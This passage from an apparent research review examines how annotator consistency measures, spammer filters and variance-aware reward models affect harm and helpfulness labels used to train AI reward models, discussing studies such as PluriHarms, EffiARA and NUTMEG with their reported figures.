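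The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed results, the researchers repeatedly drew five participants for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating was above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, draws from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and draws from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The total of 28 prompts, or 18.7%, may be the source of the published figure. The researchers don't report how many labels would change if they left out a random half, which matters because PluriHarms consists mostly of borderline prompts, where a five-person majority can easily change.

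The inconsistency ratio can also make careful readers look inconsistent. Suppose two people rate five prompts about weapons and five about money, and each set runs from harmless to dangerous. One person judges every prompt separately and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in both themes. The other reacts mainly to the topic and gives 80 to 100 for weapons and 10 to 30 for money, in steps of 5. The careful reader has a ratio slightly above 1, which counts as no better than random, while the other has a ratio of 0.04. Li and colleagues deliberately varied the severity of the prompts, so this could affect many participants. The scale's upper limit may also contribute to the link between low ratios and stricter ratings, because someone who rates every prompt in a theme near 100 has little room to vary.

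A single weight per person would miss most of the variation in this measure. In the researchers' statistical model, lasting differences between participants account for only 11% of the variance in the ratio that remains after controlling for personal traits, while differences between themes account for 51%.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered or reweighted data. They say it remains an open question whether filtering or reweighting would improve one.

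### A test on misinformation labels

Researchers have trained classifiers with consistency weights, though not on preference labels. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, introduced the EffiARA method and had six computer science students judge whether social media posts repeated known false claims about the war in Ukraine. After a two-week break, each student relabelled 120 of their earlier items. The table shows the weights, scaled to average 1.

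| Weight based on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with others | 1.07 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Agreement with self | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| Both equally | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

The two measures ranked the students in almost opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.95. Student 4 was the most consistent over time but agreed least with the others, and student 5 was the reverse. Six people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the choice of measure matters.

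Cook and colleagues then trained two language models, either on single labels or on graded labels that reflected how confident the students were. The table shows the models' F1 scores.

| Weights | BERT, single | BERT, graded | Llama, single | Llama, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.699 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.730 |
| Agreement with others | 0.698 | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.724 |
| Agreement with self | 0.690 | 0.722 | 0.751 | 0.732 |
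| Both equally | 0.677 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.756 |

Self-agreement weights beat equal weights in three of the four settings. Each model scored highest when both measures were combined, but the combined weights ranged only from 0.96 to 1.04. Such small differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.691 to 0.740, so chance probably played a large part. The best BERT result was significantly better than the unweighted model with single labels, but the two also differ in the type of label used. The corresponding gain for Llama was not significant.

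### Consistent raters who still mislead

A rater can pass every consistency check while judging the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. This annotator's preference is genuine and stable, but it concerns a different quality from the one the developer wanted to measure. The researchers suggest finding such cases by interviewing annotators or testing whether an item works differently for different groups.

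Careless annotators can be consistent too. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) studied a dataset of safety ratings and a survey of crowd workers, both of which still included the people their creators had identified as spammers. Most spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who gives everything the same score passes the time and wording checks perfectly. When annotators compare two responses, reversing the order exposes anyone who always picks the left one, but not someone who always picks the longer one without reading it.

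Fleisig and colleagues also tested three filters that depend wholly or partly on agreement between annotators. These often removed people with unusual opinions instead of spammers. On the safety ratings, two filters identified spammers best when they removed only 2% to 4% of annotators, although 15% were spammers. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as honest. When the filters removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved further from those of the honest annotators.

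They did not test filters based on self-consistency, and there is little evidence about whom such filters would exclude. In PluriHarms, age, education, income, politics and other traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio, so filtering by it might not remove any one demographic group. Filtering would still change which opinions count, because the participants who remained were stricter about harm.

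### Keeping more than one answer

When disagreement reflects real differences, a developer can try to preserve it, but ordinary reward models largely fail to. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The model scored contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties, though only slightly.

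They also tested whether a small gap in reward could identify contested pairs. They measured how often a contested pair had a smaller gap than an uncontested one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual label.

Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model that gives each response an average reward and a variance. In the model's simplest form, the difference between two rewards follows a normal distribution. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference. Suppose response A's reward is 1 point higher than response B's on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that about 16% of annotators will strongly prefer A and almost nobody will prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts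 that 40% will strongly prefer A and 11% will strongly prefer B. A model that gives each response a single reward can't distinguish these two cases.

This model scored 0.62 at finding contested pairs in MultiPref and 0.58 in HelpSteer2, and it predicted annotators' choices as well as the ordinary model did. The detection is still weak, and training the model requires several labels per pair.

Evaluation with AI judges can hide the benefit of such a model. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a judge on MultiPref, it named a winner about as often in contested pairs (73.8%) as in pairs with a clear human preference (73.1%). The main results for RGPO and RE-PO also rely on AI judges, so those tests may not reward a method for respecting disagreement.

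*NUTMEG* allows each group of annotators to have its own true label for an item. It assumes that each annotator either gives their group's true label or answers without regard to it, and estimates how often each annotator does each. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model with one true label per item. The simulated annotators followed *NUTMEG*'s own assumptions, which made the task easier.

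Recovering a small group's labels takes many labels per item. Ivey and colleagues recovered 92% of a minority's true labels with five labels per item when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but they would have needed more than 15 per item for the same accuracy when it made up 10%. On real data with demographic groups, their method improved predictions of how each group rated politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Even with separate labels for each group, a developer who wants one reward model for everyone has to decide how much each group should count.

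Demographic groups may also leave most of the disagreement between raters unexplained. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Given 100 of a person's own ratings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when given the group's average ratings instead. People's judgments therefore contain stable individual patterns, although part of the improvement may come from learning how each person uses the scale, as PEBS does.
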